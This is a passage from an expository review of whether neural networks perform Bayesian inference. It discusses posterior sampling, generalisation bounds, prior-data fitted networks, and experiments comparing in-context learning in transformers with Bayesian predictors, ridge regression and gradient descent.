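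The results on corrupted images also count against the expectation that Bayesian averaging helps on unfamiliar inputs. The Monte Carlo average was the most accurate of the three methods on familiar images, but on corrupted ones it was no better than a single network and six points worse than the ensemble. One plausible reason is that the training data barely constrain some weights. If a pixel is always black in training, for instance, posterior samples keep the random weights the prior gave that pixel, so noise there disturbs the output. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would shrink these weights. Izmailov and colleagues found that a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the most probable weights, was more robust to noise.

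No sampler can guarantee that it has found all the important regions of such a posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that their chains covered different regions of weight space but gave similar predictions on most test images. Later work has mainly reduced the computation that sampling requires. Existing samplers took considerably longer than ordinary training, even for small networks, when *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer and Nozadze, 2025) introduced a method up to ten times as fast as a leading one. A year later, Sommer and Rügamer argued that sampling now takes about as much computation as the initial training, provided each chain starts from a trained network.

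They also collected comparisons on networks with up to 73 million sampled weights, and one with 218 million in a language model. On CIFAR-10, a sampler reached 91 percent accuracy with an 11-million-weight network, compared with 90 percent for an ensemble, and assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers. But *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* found that large enough plain ensembles matched or beat ensembles whose members each had an approximate posterior, at least on data similar to the training data. Approximating the posterior more closely seems to give a modest advantage that depends on the method.

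### Why networks that can fit noise still generalise

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Mingard and colleagues recount that networks learned these labels perfectly with only a moderate increase in computation. Yet networks trained on the correct labels did well on new images. Approximation power cannot explain this success, because the same architecture can represent both a function that does well on new images and one that only fits random labels.

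A prior that favours simple functions could explain this. When the true labels follow a fairly simple pattern, a few simple functions fit them and hold most of the posterior probability. Random labels have no simple pattern, so only complex functions fit them, and there is no reason to expect the one that training finds to be right about new images.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that neural networks are not the only models that can fit noise and still generalize. Wilson fits a polynomial of order 150, penalizing higher-order coefficients more heavily. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, but given points near a simple curve, it finds that curve. A Gaussian process also reproduces neural networks' results on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels. Wilson calls this combination of a flexible model and a mild preference for simple solutions a soft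 inductive bias.

An old theorem makes the argument precise. Take any prior over functions that someone fixes before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function h satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. One suitable prior gives high probability to functions with short descriptions. Suppose a network trained on 50,000 images compresses to 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, its error rate on new images is at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. Random labels for those images, in ten classes, would take about 166,000 bits to store. The extra term would then exceed 100 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Wilson cites a bound of this type for a real CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights, which limits its error to 16.6 percent.

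The theorem applies to a single network with fixed weights, however it was trained. The prior in the formula need not have played any part in training. If the prior is very different from the network's actual inductive bias, the bound is looser but still holds. So good generalisation is no evidence that a network holds or updates probabilities, even when a theorem with a prior in it explains the result.

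### Whether the prior does all the work

A defender of curve fitting can add that when labels contain no noise, Bayes' rule only removes the functions that don't fit the data. The ranking of the remaining functions comes entirely from the prior, which depends on the architecture and how the weights are drawn. On this view, the Bayesian account amounts to fitting the data with a preference for simple functions, and no network ever revises a probability.

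Wilson's polynomial supports the reply. Its training loss is

−log P(data | w) + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of order j and γ is a number above 1. A statistician can read the second term as a penalty against wiggly curves. A Bayesian can read it as minus the logarithm of a normal prior (up to a constant) that is narrower for higher orders. Minimising the loss gives the same polynomial on either reading. It is the single most probable setting of the coefficients, and it carries no record of the alternatives.

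Wilson also describes experiments by Chiang and colleagues with a method called guess and check, which draws weights at random until a setting gives a low loss. It can generalise about as well as SGD. Both sides can use this result. Guess and check samples a posterior directly, since it draws from the prior and rejects whatever fails to fit, but it also involves nothing like gradual learning.

The reply seems right about individual networks. But the Bayesian calculation is more specific than a general preference for simplicity, because it predicts how often each function should appear across many training runs. Those predictions were accurate for clean MNIST labels and poor for partly random ones. Neither result shows whether a trained network weighs hypotheses about a new input, since the probabilities of those hypotheses would have to be in the network's activity.

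### Programs and functions

Zach Furman's 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that deep learning succeeds by searching for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. The model for this is Solomonoff induction, an ideal Bayesian learner that considers every possible program and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Furman hypothesizes that gradient descent reaches similar solutions in a completely different way.

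The clearest evidence comes from a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around like hours on a clock. It trained on about 30 percent of the possible pairs and soon got all of them right, but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, an effect known as grokking. Researchers examined the weights and found that the network had learned to place numbers around circles and add their angles. This structure appeared at about the same time as accuracy on unseen pairs improved.

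Grokking fits the hypothesis, but it complicates the claim that SGD samples a posterior. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped each run when the network first got every training example right. In a grokking run, they would have recorded the memorised solution and missed the general one that appears later. The function that training finds can therefore depend heavily on when training stops, even though the posterior over functions that fit the training set stays the same.

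Furman's hypothesis concerns the kind of function that training finds and the way training selects it. This is Furman's answer to the obvious objection that programs compute functions, so a search for programs is just another kind of function approximation. A linear regression can only find straight lines, whereas deep learning searches a space that contains almost any efficient computation, with a strong bias toward some over others. Furman also counts something as a program only if it combines simple steps that each depend on a few inputs, which excludes a table that looks up the whole input at once. This gives the hypothesis real content, but it is still a claim about which functions networks learn. Even if it is true, it does not follow that any network maintains several candidate programs and updates their probabilities.

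Simplicity also needs an independent definition. Commenting on the work of Mingard and others, Furman agrees that random weights strongly favour simple functions, but warns that this claim can easily become a tautology. If "simple" meant "likely under random weights", the claim would be true by definition. The compression measure avoids this problem.

A bias toward simplicity does not make every function with a short description easy to learn. Networks struggle with the earlier puzzle about odd and even numbers of ones, even though a very short program solves it. The result on seven-bit functions is consistent with this because it puts only an upper limit on a function's probability, so simple functions can be rare too, even though complex ones must be. A prior based on program length alone would wrongly predict that networks learn to solve the puzzle easily. Furman also leaves open whether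 simplicity is the right name for whatever training favours.

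## Small networks compared with the exact Bayesian answer

Researchers can check a network's forecasts against Bayes' rule if they choose the prior themselves. For each training sequence, they draw a new task from the prior and train the network to predict each answer from the examples before it. Then they fix the weights, give the network new sequences, and compare its forecast at every position with the posterior predictive, which they can calculate. The hypotheses in this comparison are possible explanations of the current input. Most of these experiments examine only the network's outputs, so they provide little evidence about whether its activity contains a posterior.

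### Networks trained on invented datasets

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned this design into a practical tool, the prior-data fitted network. It learns by amortised inference, like the network that predicted insect lengths, but each training input is a whole dataset. A program draws a function from the prior, uses it to generate the dataset, and hides some of the labels for the network to predict. For numerical labels, the network outputs a probability for each range of values, as in a histogram.

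The first test used Gaussian processes, which have an exact formula for the posterior predictive. In an example with two data points, the network's averages and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the correct ones. Its predictions stayed close to the exact answer on datasets of up to 2,000 points, and more training brought them closer. When the smoothness and scale of the functions were also unknown, there was no exact formula, but the network scored better than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster.

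*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) shows one way a transformer could do this. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process is the curve that minimises the squared errors on the examples plus a penalty for roughness. In this construction, the network approximates that curve by starting with a flat one. At each layer, attention measures how far the curve misses each example and corrects the curve, giving more weight to examples near the query. The remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. A parallel calculation gives the variance, and the final layers turn the mean and variance into a histogram.

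A network with these weights fits a curve to the examples in its context, and the result is the Bayesian forecast. It never holds a list of candidate functions with a probability for each. The construction proves only that suitable weights exist, but the errors of the networks that Kang and colleagues trained fell with depth, as the construction predicts.

The best-known networks of this type are the TabPFN models, which make predictions from tables of data. A chemist can supply known compounds and their properties as context, as in *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), and get predictions for new compounds without changing any weights. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the first release handled tables of 1,000 rows, while the latest handles a million and ranks first among 89 methods on a standard benchmark. On a harder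 benchmark, carefully tuned conventional networks did better on very large tables and on some tables where the test rows came from later dates or new groups, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 matched the conventional networks on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

Nobody knows the true prior for real tables, so these results can't show that the forecasts are correct posteriors. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes a rival set of models, notes that how well such a network works on a real table depends on how closely the table resembles those drawn from its training prior.

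### A matching task that a simple rule can solve

Agarwal and colleagues designed tasks with known posteriors and far too many possibilities for a network to memorise. The tasks were learning a matching, tracking the state of a hidden Markov model, regression, and recalling the value stored with a given key. They compared a transformer with an LSTM, an MLP (an ordinary feedforward network) and Mamba, a newer network that reads a sequence step by step and lets each input control what stays in memory.

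In the matching task, each input goes with a different output, and all matchings are equally likely at the start. With four inputs (1 to 4) and four outputs (A to D), there are 24 matchings. If the first revealed pair is 1 and B, six matchings remain. Input 2 goes with A in two of them, C in two and D in two, so each unused output has probability 1/3.

| Pairs revealed | Matchings left | Probability of each unused output | Entropy in bits |
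|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 6 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The experiment used 20 inputs, which allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings. The entropy of the transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by only 0.003 bits on average, so it must have learned something more general than a table of answers.

But spreading the probability evenly over the unused outputs gives the same numbers and is much simpler. A network that follows this rule needs only 20 yes-or-no marks to record which outputs have appeared, and never has to represent any of the 10¹⁸ matchings. Since the rule and the full Bayesian calculation always agree about a new input, comparing their forecasts cannot show which one the network uses. The LSTM also succeeded at this task, and Agarwal and colleagues say this is because it only has to remember the set of outputs seen so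 far.

The rule fails if an input repeats after its partner has been revealed. The paper describes the task as one in which inputs never repeat, but one of its captions describes the transformer's uncertainty dropping to almost zero when they do. If inputs repeat, the network must store the revealed pairs. A list of these pairs determines the whole posterior, because every matching that fits them is equally probable. The list could therefore be called a compressed posterior, as a Bayesian might prefer, or a memory of the examples, as a sceptic might.

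A forecast can also have the right entropy but the wrong probabilities. After the pair 1 and B, a forecast of 1/3 each for A, B and C would have exactly the right entropy, even though B is impossible and D, which is possible, gets no probability.

### What the MLP could see

The MLP did very badly at matching, with an average error of 1.85 bits. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference of this kind needs a mechanism, such as attention, that can look things up by content. However, the paper is inconsistent about the MLP's input. In one passage the MLP receives the whole context, and in another it processes each position independently.

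Judging by the size of its error, the MLP performed like a network that sees only the current input and ignores the earlier pairs. Such a network can do no better than give all 20 outputs equal probability. Its average error over 19 positions would be 1.11 bits if inputs never repeated and 1.85 bits if each input were an independent random draw. If the MLP never received the earlier pairs, its failure is not evidence about whether feedforward networks can learn Bayesian forecasts.

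### Tracking a hidden state

For the second main task, each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. The input began with a description of the model's transition and emission probabilities, so the network only had to work out the current hidden state. The correct update multiplies the probability of having just moved to each state by the probability that the state emits the observed symbol, then rescales the products to sum to one.

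The paper is also inconsistent about what the network had to predict. One section says it was the next symbol. The description of the experiment says it was the posterior over the hidden state, and the scores compare the output's entropy with that posterior's entropy, so the posterior is more likely. That would make the result less surprising, because the network would have been trained to output a belief state directly, rather than having to learn one from symbols alone.

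The researchers trained on sequences with 20 predictions and also tested longer ones. The table gives the average entropy error in bits.

| Network | 20 predictions | 30 predictions | 50 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| Transformer without attention in its top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.555 | 1.79 |
| MLP | 0.409 | not given | 0.402 |

Agarwal and colleagues see the transformer's small errors on longer sequences as strong evidence that it learned a general updating rule. They report that the error grows smoothly, with no jump after position 20, but judging by their averages, it seems to jump there and then grow slowly. A transformer that reads from left to right makes the same first 20 predictions however long the sequence is, so for the average error over 30 predictions to reach 0.0125 bits, the last ten must average about 0.037 bits. That is about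 500 times the error within the training length. The next 20 predictions average about 0.053 bits.

An error of 0.05 bits is still small, and a memorised procedure for exactly 20 steps would probably do much worse. The network seems to have learned a good approximation to the updating rule, but one that is nearly exact only at the lengths used in training. The second row of the table shows that accuracy at the training length does not guarantee accuracy at longer lengths. The transformer with less attention was also accurate at the training length, but by 50 predictions its error was about 60 times that of the full transformer.

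In another test, relabelling the hidden states did not change the transformer's accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prior treats all labels alike, so a relabelled model is another typical draw from the training distribution.

In the comparison of architectures, Mamba's error on hidden-state tracking was 0.024 bits and the transformer's was 0.049 bits. The transformer's error was more than 600 times the figure in the first row of the table. The LSTM failed at hidden-state tracking. On recall, the transformer scored 100 percent, Mamba scored 97.8 percent, and the LSTM did no better than chance.

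Agarwal and colleagues also found that, in the matching task, part of the transformer's activity lay along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the correct forecast. When inputs never repeat, that entropy depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, so a network that only counted pairs could produce the same curve. Mamba's activity on the hidden-state task is more suggestive because it formed five clusters, one for each state.

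### Making the simple rule fail

A small change to the matching task makes the full Bayesian forecast differ from the rule that spreads probability evenly over unused outputs. Suppose that half the sequences use a random matching and half use a rotation, which moves every input the same number of places around a circle. Suppose also that there are four items and the first two pairs are 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. A rotation produces these pairs with probability 1/4 and a random matching with probability 1/12, so the posterior probability of a rotation is 0.75. The Bayesian forecast that 3 goes to 4 is then 0.75 + 0.25/2 = 0.875, while the rule about unused outputs gives 0.50.

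Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained small transformers on this task with 16 items. When the tokens were ordinary integers with fixed meanings, the networks came fairly close to the Bayesian answer, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. They failed when the tokens were arbitrary symbols and each sequence began with a new list giving the symbols' order on the circle. The error was then 1.28 bits, and making the networks over 100 times larger did not help.

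Networks handled arbitrary symbols with an error of 0.009 bits when the symbols had a fixed order that the network could learn during training. When the special matchings consisted of swaps, where 1 goes to 5 and 5 goes back to 1, networks also handled symbols that changed meaning in every sequence. A network can detect a swap without arithmetic because the same two symbols recur.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the symbols are called, provided the reader can decode them. The successes show that these networks can weigh one class of explanations against another, as well as mark used outputs. The failure shows that they learned to make Bayesian forecasts for particular structures they could recognise, rather than learning a general method that works on any hypotheses.

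### Predicting a network's mistakes

Successful training should make the network agree with the exact Bayesian answer on familiar sequences. A more demanding test is to work out which mistakes a Bayesian with the training prior would make on unfamiliar sequences, and check whether the network makes them too. Feder and Urbanke (2026) ran this test on several kinds of random sequence in *Learning Source Structure*.

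One of them was the coin game from earlier. The researchers trained one transformer on the game's two coins and another on coins of every possible bias, then tested both networks on those two coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For two Bayesians with the corresponding priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

In a harder family, each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of values. The two values changed independently, each with probabilities that depended only on its own previous value. After training, the researchers randomly reassigned the 64 labels without giving the new assignment to the transformer or the Bayesian predictor. The sequence no longer split into two independent parts, but the Bayesian predictor's prior assigned zero probability to any other structure. More evidence could not correct this mistake, so the Bayesian predictor's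 loss should stay a fixed amount above the best possible loss. Feder and Urbanke calculated this amount in advance as 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's excess loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

A predictor that only counted which token follows which would eventually recover from the reassigned labels, but the transformer behaved like a Bayesian committed to the wrong family of explanations. The curve-fitting description alone gives no reason to expect an error this large.

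The table includes two more tests. In one, the probabilities governing both values changed partway through the sequence, which should make the extra loss twice as large as when only one set changes. In the other, the researchers measured how much it helps to use the order of earlier tokens, for instance by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. All figures are in bits.

| Test | Bayesian prediction | Transformer |
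|---|---|---|
| Total gain from the specialised coin prior | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Excess loss after the labels changed | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Extra loss when both sets of probabilities changed | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Gain from using token order | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The match on the third test is less impressive than it looks because, as Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show the doubling. The predictions made when a token first appeared are more informative, since the network had no record of what usually follows that token. A transformer trained on a family where some tokens are common after every other token used that pattern about as well as the Bayesian predictor. Another transformer, trained on a family without a shared pattern, gave almost equal probabilities to all the tokens.

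The match also depended on network size and the amount of training. When the assignment of labels to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer transformers had an excess loss of about 0.14 bits after 1,024 tokens, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor given no information about the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 bits of the Bayesian predictor given the family. Because the two kinds of network came close to predictors with different priors, an investigator who chose the prior after seeing the results could have called both Bayesian.

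Feder and Urbanke accept that agreement in loss "does not establish posterior computation". They suggest that attention collects the relevant counts and later layers turn them into a forecast, which would give the same results with or without an explicit list of hypotheses.

### Longer inputs and weaker updates

A wrong prior is not always so harmful. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied networks that estimate many unknown rates at once. For example, a network might take the number of accidents each of 512 drivers had in a year and estimate each driver's underlying accident rate. A driver with no accidents probably has a rate above zero, and the other drivers' records help estimate how far above. Each hypothesis is a possible distribution of rates across drivers.

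The researchers trained transformers on data from randomly generated distributions of rates. They proved that an ideal Bayesian with this training prior does almost as well as someone who knows the true distribution, for any true distribution whose rates stay below a known limit. The extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of drivers. The prior works because it puts enough probability near every possible true distribution for the data to outweigh the prior. In the experiment with reassigned labels, the prior excluded the truth, so no amount of data could correct it.

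This guarantee covers inputs of the training length. The transformers in this study had no information about position, and attention takes weighted averages. Their estimate for each driver therefore depends on that driver's count and on the proportions of different counts in the input, but not on the number of drivers. Appending a copy of the dataset leaves every estimate the same, whereas a Bayesian who took the copy for new data would become more confident.

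In the coin game, suppose a network of this kind is trained only on pairs of flips and then given four heads. Bayes' rule puts the odds on coin A at 4⁴, or 256 to 1. The network detects only that all the flips were heads, so it gives the answer it learned for two heads, 16 to 1, as Bayes' rule would if each flip counted for half as much. In general, a network trained on n observations and tested on a larger number m weights each observation by n/m, so the total weight of the evidence stays at n observations however large m is.

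Cannella and colleagues tested this prediction with transformers trained on two candidate distributions of rates, for which they could calculate the exact answer. They compared the outputs with Bayesian estimates that gave the evidence various weights. For each combination of training and test lengths, the estimate with a weight of about n/m matched best. In their other experiments, networks trained on 512 observations kept improving for a while on longer inputs, but the improvement could level off.

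The averaging that weakens the updates also seems to keep such networks stable. Kang and colleagues found that transformers without it failed on datasets larger than those in training, while transformers with it stayed reliable at larger sizes. They note that one TabPFN model trained on datasets of at most 2,048 rows remained competitive at 10,000.

The curve-fitting description better explains the weakened updates, because they follow from the network applying the same fixed mapping to a longer input. Someone who knew only the training prior would have predicted odds of 256 to 1. But the prior is still needed to explain why the network learned to answer 16 to 1 after two heads. The result may not carry over to language models, which do receive information about position and could use it to count.

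## When the training tasks are few: memorised tasks or a general rule

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers drew a new task for every training sequence. If they instead draw a limited list of tasks once and reuse it throughout training, two priors are reasonable, one covering only the listed tasks and one covering every task that could have been listed. As before, the hypotheses are about what produced the current input, and most of the evidence comes from the network's outputs.

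### Two priors for the same data

Suppose each task is a slope w, and each example is a pair (x, y) with y = wx plus normal noise of variance 1. A prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 3).

Suppose first that only slopes 1 and 2 occurred in training, equally often. Slope 1 misses both points by 1, so its squared errors total 2. Slope 2 fits the first point exactly and misses the second by 1, so its total is 1. A slope's likelihood is proportional to exp(−total/2), so the odds on slope 2 are exp(0.5), or 1.65 to 1. Its posterior probability is 0.62, and the posterior mean slope is 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 2 = 1.62.

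Now suppose that the prior is a standard normal distribution over all slopes. The posterior mean is then

Σxy / (Σx² + 1) = 8/6 = 1.33

Ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large slopes, gives the same answer. Removing the penalty leaves ordinary least squares, which gives 8/5 = 1.60.

The difference matters more for a new task. If the true slope is −1 and the examples are (1, −1) and (2, −2), the list prior gives a slope of 1.00, because that is the nearest slope on its list, and more data from the same task will not change this. Ridge regression gives −0.83 and gets closer to −1 with more examples.

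### The number of tasks at which transformers switch

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues ran this experiment in eight dimensions, so each task was a set of eight slopes. They drew a list of tasks from a standard normal distribution and used it to generate 128 million sequences of up to 16 noisy examples each. They trained an eight-layer transformer on these sequences, then compared its predictions with those of the two Bayesian predictors.

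With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformer's error closely matched that of a Bayesian with the list prior. The transformer did well on the listed tasks and badly on new ones. With longer lists, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and eventually it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does. At that point, a Bayesian with the list prior still did much worse than the transformer on new tasks.

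Raventós and colleagues also trained on more sequences without adding tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training favoured memorising the tasks. Above it, the extra training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though the list prior would have given a lower training loss. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which did not change when the researchers trained it four times as long.

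The transformer may have remembered the tasks imprecisely. To test this, the researchers blurred the list prior by replacing each task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred memory. They also drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. Above the threshold, the transformer matched the best predictor for the Laplace distribution, so it had learned something about how the tasks were distributed and was not just using ridge regression.

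### Whether the general rule is Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, meaning non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. By the theorem about the lowest loss, the best predictor for the training data uses the list prior. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression has not reached that minimum, so optimality on the training data cannot explain its behaviour.

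But ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under a normal prior, and the researchers drew the training tasks from a normal distribution. A statistician who saw 30,000 normally distributed tasks might well adopt that prior for the next one. So the experiment refutes the Bayesian account in which the prior is the list of training tasks, but not the one in which the prior is a normal distribution inferred from them.

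A common objection is that a prior chosen after seeing a network's answers can fit almost any behaviour. Suppose the network answers 1.50 in the example above. A normal prior with mean 0 and variance 3 gives exactly that answer, and so does one with mean 1 and variance 1. When the prior variance is 1, the posterior mean is (8 + prior mean)/6, so we can reproduce any answer by choosing a suitable prior mean.

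The claim becomes testable if the prior must stay the same across prompts. If both y values change sign, the prior with mean 0 gives −1.50 and the prior with mean 1 gives −1.17. A second prompt can therefore rule out a prior chosen to fit the first.

Some patterns of answers also conflict with every prior. If the noise is normal with a known variance, the posterior mean of the slope depends on the examples only through Σxy and Σx². For fixed inputs, it never falls when Σxy rises, because its rate of increase is proportional to the posterior variance, which cannot be negative. A network whose estimated slope fell in this case, or whose answer depended on the order of the examples, would not be Bayesian under any prior. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, tested the effect of order on transformers trained for linear regression and found that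 it made no difference to their performance.

These checks are fairly weak, since many ordinary statistical methods would pass them. A stronger test is to predict which prior a network will follow. Raventós and colleagues specified both priors when they designed their experiment, but they had to run it to find out when the transformer would switch between them.

### Predicting the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict the switch by treating training itself as Bayesian updating. They consider two candidate predictors. The memorising one uses the list prior, and the generalising one uses the distribution that produced the list. The network's forecast is a weighted average of theirs, and the weights come from

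log odds on memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much worse the generalising predictor does on the training tasks. ΔK is the extra complexity of the memorising predictor, which has to store every task. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor, then raised the result to the power β. They fitted α, β and γ to the behaviour of real transformers.

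Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the odds favour the simpler general rule. The evidence for memorising grows with N and may eventually outweigh the complexity term. If α = 0.5, γ × ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 20, for instance, the odds are even after 40,000 steps. Doubling ΔK raises that to 160,000 steps. A longer list of training tasks also tends to make ΔL smaller, which delays the switch further.

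This explains why the transformers that Panwar and colleagues trained on between 128 and 2,048 tasks first learned to solve new tasks as well as ridge regression, then partly lost the ability as they memorised the training tasks. In grokking, memorisation comes first. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the basic pattern in a simplified model, where the error on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many.

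Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula on linear regression, classification, and guessing which kind of ball will come out of an urn. They varied the size of the networks, the length of the prompts and the dimension of the tasks. For each combination, they fitted the three constants to some of the results from 11 training runs and predicted the rest. On average, the formula explained 97 percent of the variation in the transformers' linear-regression predictions. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

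This is much better than choosing a prior afterwards, because three constants have to cover many different conditions. But the constants show how far training departs from Bayes' rule. An ideal Bayesian would count each training sequence in full, which means α = 0. The fit needs a larger α, because at α = 0 the formula predicts that memorising takes over far too soon. The complexity estimate also failed in three of the classification conditions, where Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. Their formula covers only prompts from the training tasks, so its success is little evidence of how well it would predict a network's answers to prompts from new tasks.

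The posterior in this formula is also unusual because its evidence is the training data and its hypotheses are ways of answering prompts. One trained network blends the forecasts of both predictors, in proportions that stay fixed from prompt to prompt. Each predictor contains the hypotheses about the current task.

### Whether there is a real threshold

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that extra training above the threshold only makes a transformer more like ridge regression. In their experiments, some transformers moved closer to both predictors at once, but approached the memorising one faster. If this continued, they would all memorise eventually. This evidence against the claim is limited, because the examples they single out had 256 and 512 tasks, well below both thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found. Wurgaft and colleagues also accept that the time needed to memorise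 could become infinite if the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

Later evidence favours a real threshold. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), each task was a chain that generates sequences. The time a transformer took to memorise its K tasks grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², which suggests that with more than about 7,000 tasks it would never memorise them. With more than about 256 tasks, the transformers memorised only some of them, and extending that trend suggests that they would memorise none with more than about 5,000. Both thresholds are extrapolations, but they come from different measurements and roughly agree.

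Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a threshold mathematically for a much simpler network. It has a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns attention weights into positive numbers adding up to one. For tasks with d dimensions, the network has about d² adjustable numbers, which is enough to learn in which directions the tasks vary but too few to store a long list of them. With very long prompts and plenty of training data, the network does as well on new tasks as on training tasks once the number of training tasks reaches d. A Bayesian with the list prior would need a number of training tasks that grows exponentially with d to do as well on new ones.

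The theory explains how the threshold grows with dimension but not how high it is. Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension, whereas the theory predicts one. Full transformers can store far more than a single linear layer, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Consistent with this, adding layers to the smaller transformer raised its threshold, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold of the bigger one.

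### Gradient descent inside a transformer

According to a rival account of in-context learning, which does not involve priors, a transformer uses gradient descent to fit a small model to the examples in its prompt. The gradient descent steps happen in the transformer's activations, while its weights stay fixed.

In the example with two points, gradient descent on half the squared error starts from a slope of 0 and uses a step size of 0.1. The table also shows the results when the loss includes the ridge penalty, w²/2.

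| Steps | Slope without penalty | Slope with ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Limit | 1.60 | 1.33 |

With the penalty, gradient descent arrives at the posterior mean under the normal prior. It is one way of computing the Bayesian answer.

Attention can also easily carry out a single step of gradient descent. If the slope starts at 0 and the step size is s, the new slope is s × Σxy, so the prediction for a new input q is s × Σ y(xq), summed over the examples. A linear attention layer can compute this by multiplying the new input by each earlier x and using the results to weight the y values. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) constructs weights for such a layer and compares them with the weights found by training. After a simple rescaling, the two sets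 matched closely enough that averaging them did not increase the loss.

Deeper networks matched gradient descent less closely. Transformers with two or five linear attention layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. They behaved like an improved version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, although the five-layer comparison required tuning ten extra constants. Standard attention matched less well than linear attention. The regression data had no noise.

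*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers of different depths with several textbook methods. On data without noise, a single step of gradient descent matched one-layer transformers best, though not very accurately. Ridge regression best matched those with two to four layers, and least squares those with eight or more. On noisy data, a 16-layer transformer behaved like ridge regression, and the penalty that fitted it best was always the one Bayes' rule requires, the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

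They also trained probes on the internal activity of a transformer. They could decode a quantity corresponding to Σxy from around layer 7 and the estimated slopes from around layer 12, the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. This is evidence about the activity produced by one input, but only about a best estimate of the slopes. The full posterior also includes the uncertainty in each slope, which they did not probe for.

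Researchers disagree about the exact algorithm. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proposes a version of gradient descent that scales the gradient differently in different directions. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. In the two-point example, the curvature, including the penalty, is 6, so a second-order method would divide 8 by 6 and reach 1.33 in one step.

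Panwar and colleagues suggest that these accounts are compatible with the Bayesian one, because gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that a small network can compute. This fits Akyürek and colleagues' finding that larger networks come closer to the Bayesian answer. In Marr's terms, Bayes' rule would describe what the network computes, and gradient descent would describe how it computes it.

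But the two accounts make different predictions when the approximation is poor. In the two-point example, a single gradient step of size 1/6 happens to give exactly the Bayesian slope of 1.33. With larger inputs, such as the examples (3, 6) and (6, 12), the Bayesian slope is 90/46 = 1.96, close to the true slope of 2, while the same step size gives 90/6 = 15. von Oswald and colleagues ran a test of this kind by giving their trained one-layer network inputs from a wider range than in training. The network's error rose along with that of gradient descent, which Bayes' rule did not predict.

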